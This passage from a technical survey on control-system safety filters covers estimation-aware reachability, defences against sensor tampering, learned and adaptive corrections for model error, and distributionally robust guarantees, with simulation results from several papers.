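A robot's uncertainty changes as it moves, so a safety margin large enough for the worst moment is larger than necessary most of the time. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) includes the uncertainty in the reachability problem. Its state consists of the variables that are known exactly, estimates of the others, and the covariance matrix, which describes how large the estimation errors are likely to be in each direction.

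Paudel and Borquez change the usual Hamilton-Jacobi reachability game in two ways. They enlarge the unsafe set by κ standard deviations of the position error, taken in the most uncertain direction. They also let an imagined adversary choose how far each measurement differs from its predicted value, up to κ standard deviations, because nobody can predict how much a new measurement will shift the estimate. The rest of the calculation is standard, except that a car with three state variables now needs nine, so they approximate the value function with a neural network.

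Whenever the exact value is positive, a robot moving in a plane is outside the unsafe set with probability at least 1 − e^{−κ²/2}, which is 98.9% for κ = 3 and 86.5% for κ = 2. This bound holds at each moment, not over a whole run, and only if the errors are Gaussian and the covariance is correct. The network also adds error, and in a comparison with a grid calculation it classified 4% to 9% of the unsafe set as safe.

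The simulations covered a vehicle evading a pursuer, a drone in wind, and a car whose position readings became noisier as it drove away from a beacon. The noise was deliberately large. The table gives collision rates for κ = 3. For the pursuit test, it shows results for the middle of three levels of initial uncertainty.

| Filter | Pursuit | Drone | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 100% | 93.4% |
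| Ordinary reachability applied to the estimate | 26.9% | 70.8% | 61.3% |
| The same, with a margin for typical uncertainty | 8.5% | 0.2% | 0.15% |
| The same, with a margin for the largest uncertainty | 5.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Barrier function for the estimate and its covariance | 5.2% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Estimation-aware reachability | 0.3% | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary reachability is optimal when the state is known exactly, but in the pursuit test it prevented hardly any collisions because it reacted when the pursuer was already too close. Large fixed margins did as well as the new estimation-aware filter with the drone and the car, but they kept the car's filter active 49% of the time, compared with 29% for the estimation-aware filter. In the pursuit test, the fixed margins failed because corrections to the state estimate used them up. The estimation-aware filter was also cautious in that test, intervening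 in 99% of runs.

### Readings that someone has altered

If an attacker alters the sensor readings, the filter applies its safety condition to the false state, so the real state can become unsafe. Suppose the tank is at 1.1 but the reading is 0. The filter with γ = 0.5 then allows an inflow of up to 0.4, when at the true level it would require draining at least 0.15. A measurement-robust condition helps only if the false readings stay within its error bound. Alarms that compare readings with predictions limit how much an attacker can alter the readings without being detected, and the volume metric discussed earlier measures the size of the set of states that such undetected attacks can cause.

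One defence against sensor tampering is a monitor based on reachable sets. *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets* (Escudero, Chong and colleagues, 2023) describes one that checks the commands going to the plant instead of the sensor readings. It uses an ellipsoid, computed before operation, that is meant to contain every command compatible with the plant staying safe under hidden tampering. A command outside the ellipsoid is a sign that tampering is driving the plant towards a critical state, but a command inside doesn't rule this out, because the ellipsoid is an over-approximation. The paper tests the monitor in simulation on a three-tank system.

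### A wrong model

An engineer can cover model error with a fixed bound, just as for a disturbance. With its coefficient raised from 0.5 to 0.55, the car certificate remains valid for brakes up to 9% weaker than expected. Large bounds make a controller overly conservative, so many researchers instead reduce the model error during operation.

Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, learn only the part of the model error that matters for safety. The difference between the predicted and actual ḣ has the form b(x) + a(x)·u, however many state variables the system has. They run the machine, fit a and b to the observed changes in h, add the correction to the filter's constraint and repeat, giving the correction more weight each round. On a Segway whose mass and electrical parameters differed from the model by up to 15%,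 the uncorrected filter failed to keep the machine within its limits, but the filter with the learned correction eventually succeeded. Any remaining error in a and b still weakens safety, and the method does not bound that error.

Adaptive control assumes more about the error, such as a known formula with unknown constants. In *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control* (Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy, 2025), the real system follows a simulated reference system with known dynamics. The filter keeps a buffer between the reference system and the unsafe set that is larger than the current gap between the real and reference systems. As the controller adapts, the gap closes and the buffer shrinks to a small chosen value. The proof requires known ranges for the constants and a safe region without passages too narrow for the initial error, and it does not account for limits on the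 input.

In a simulation, a mass on a spring and damper of unknown strength had to avoid a pillar. All four adaptive methods in the comparison had a violation rate of zero. The two older methods kept a distance that depended on how widely the spring and damper constants could vary, while the two new ones let the mass move closer as their errors shrank.

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) tests cases where the assumed formula is wrong. Its method trains a small network on recent flight data to predict the model error, then bounds the remaining error using conformal prediction weighted towards recent data. The barrier condition must hold for every error within that bound. The paper compares this method with a robust filter, which uses a worst-case bound estimated from data, and with an adaptive filter. The table gives the share of time in violation and, in brackets, the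 average distance from the obstacle in metres. In the simulation, the model error changed over time. The real drone weighed 38 grams and flew in a 7.6 metre-per-second wind.

| Method | Simulation, one obstacle | Real drone in wind |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0% (1.59) | 0.06% (0.27) |
| Adaptive | 42.5% (0.28) | 53% (0.06) |
| Learned during the run | 0% (0.36) | 0.38% (0.16) |
| Learned beforehand | 0% (0.16) | 0.41% (0.14) |

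The adaptive filter's simulation result was measured after tuning. The filter had no violations when the error kept a fixed form that matched its formula, but without a formula matched to that form, it was in violation 92% of the time in one such test. On the real drone, every method broke the limit at some point. Starting the learned correction after 4 seconds of data instead of 20 raised its violation rate to 1.43%. It still spent far less time in violation than the adaptive filter, but its deepest violations were worse, with the lowest h averaging −0.23, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the adaptive filter.

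Pan and colleagues describe their guarantee as safety with a chosen probability, 60% in simulation and 90% on the drone. This is the probability that the true model error is within the bound at a given moment, which is much weaker than a guarantee about a whole flight. In several simulation tests, the true error was outside the bound about 40% of the time, yet no violations occurred, probably because most of those errors did not push the robot towards an obstacle when it was at the limit.

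### Are worst-case guarantees more robust than probabilities?

A worst-case guarantee covers every pattern of disturbances within the bound, including patterns that are practically impossible under the assumed probability model. Suppose the tank's disturbance at each step still has the Gaussian distribution assumed earlier, but keeps one value throughout each run instead of varying. A's level then settles at five times the disturbance, and the chance of an overflow in 50 steps rises from one in 100 million to 1.9%. The worst-case guarantee for A would still hold if the disturbance stayed within 0.2.

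A's worst-case guarantee does not cover disturbances above its bound of 0.2, which Gaussian noise often exceeds. Exceeding the bound hardly matters when the disturbances are independent, but the guarantee does not show this. Raising the bound to 0.3 does not help, because A then fails the test. Worst-case guarantees are therefore more robust than probabilistic ones to mistakes about the pattern of disturbances, but not to mistakes about their size.

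### Guarding against a whole family of distributions

Distributionally robust methods take a middle course. The engineer specifies an ambiguity set, which contains the distributions that might be the true one, and the guarantee must hold for all of them. One such set contains all distributions with a given mean and variance. Cantelli's inequality, with its limit of 1/(1 + k²), holds for every distribution in this set. The table applies it to the settled tank, assuming that successive disturbances are uncorrelated.

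| Controller | Overflow, Gaussian noise | Overflow, worst distribution |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 in 10^10 | at most 2.5% |
| B, target 0.8 | 0.13% | at most 10% |
| B, target 1 | 6.7% | at most 31% |

The order stays the same, but A's near-certainty of safety disappears, because it came almost entirely from the shape of the Gaussian tail.

*Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* (Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2019) sets the threshold of a tampering alarm without assuming Gaussian noise. The alarm combines the differences between sensor readings and predictions into a number z, which is never negative. Without tampering, the average of z equals the number of sensors, here two, so z exceeds a threshold t with probability at most 2/t. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 5% therefore requires t = 40, compared with about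 6 if the noise is known to be Gaussian.

In simulations with heavy-tailed noise, the Gaussian threshold gave 29.81% false alarms instead of 5%, and the robust threshold gave 0.83%. Noise of the stated shape and variance would produce only about 6% with the Gaussian threshold, so the simulated noise probably had a larger variance than stated. The worst distribution with the stated variance would produce 33%. The robust threshold is less secure, because hidden tampering can be about 2.6 times as large before the alarm goes off, and the reachable set under tampering grows accordingly.

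Another kind of ambiguity set contains all distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance of a sample. This distance is the smallest average shift in outcomes that turns one distribution into the other. If the average shift is at most r, at most a share r/s of outcomes can shift by more than s. The failure probability is therefore at most r/s plus the probability of coming within s of failure under the original distribution. If A's settled levels may differ from the Gaussian by an average of 0.01, choosing s = 0.6 limits the chance of an overflow at a given moment to 1.8%.

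In *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026) use such a set in a filter that follows a high-performance controller for a while and then switches to a certified backup. The filter chooses only the switching time. For each candidate time, it simulates sampled disturbances and compares the share of simulations that fail with a threshold adjusted for the Wasserstein distance. They tested the filter on a simple car model, a racing car and a fighter jet.

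The engineer still has to choose the distance, which takes the place of the disturbance bound. More data can justify a smaller distance if conditions do not change. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) derives one distance from an adaptive controller's limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model, which requires no noise samples. It derives a second from observations of the surroundings. The resulting guarantee applies to each step separately, so risk can still add up over a run.
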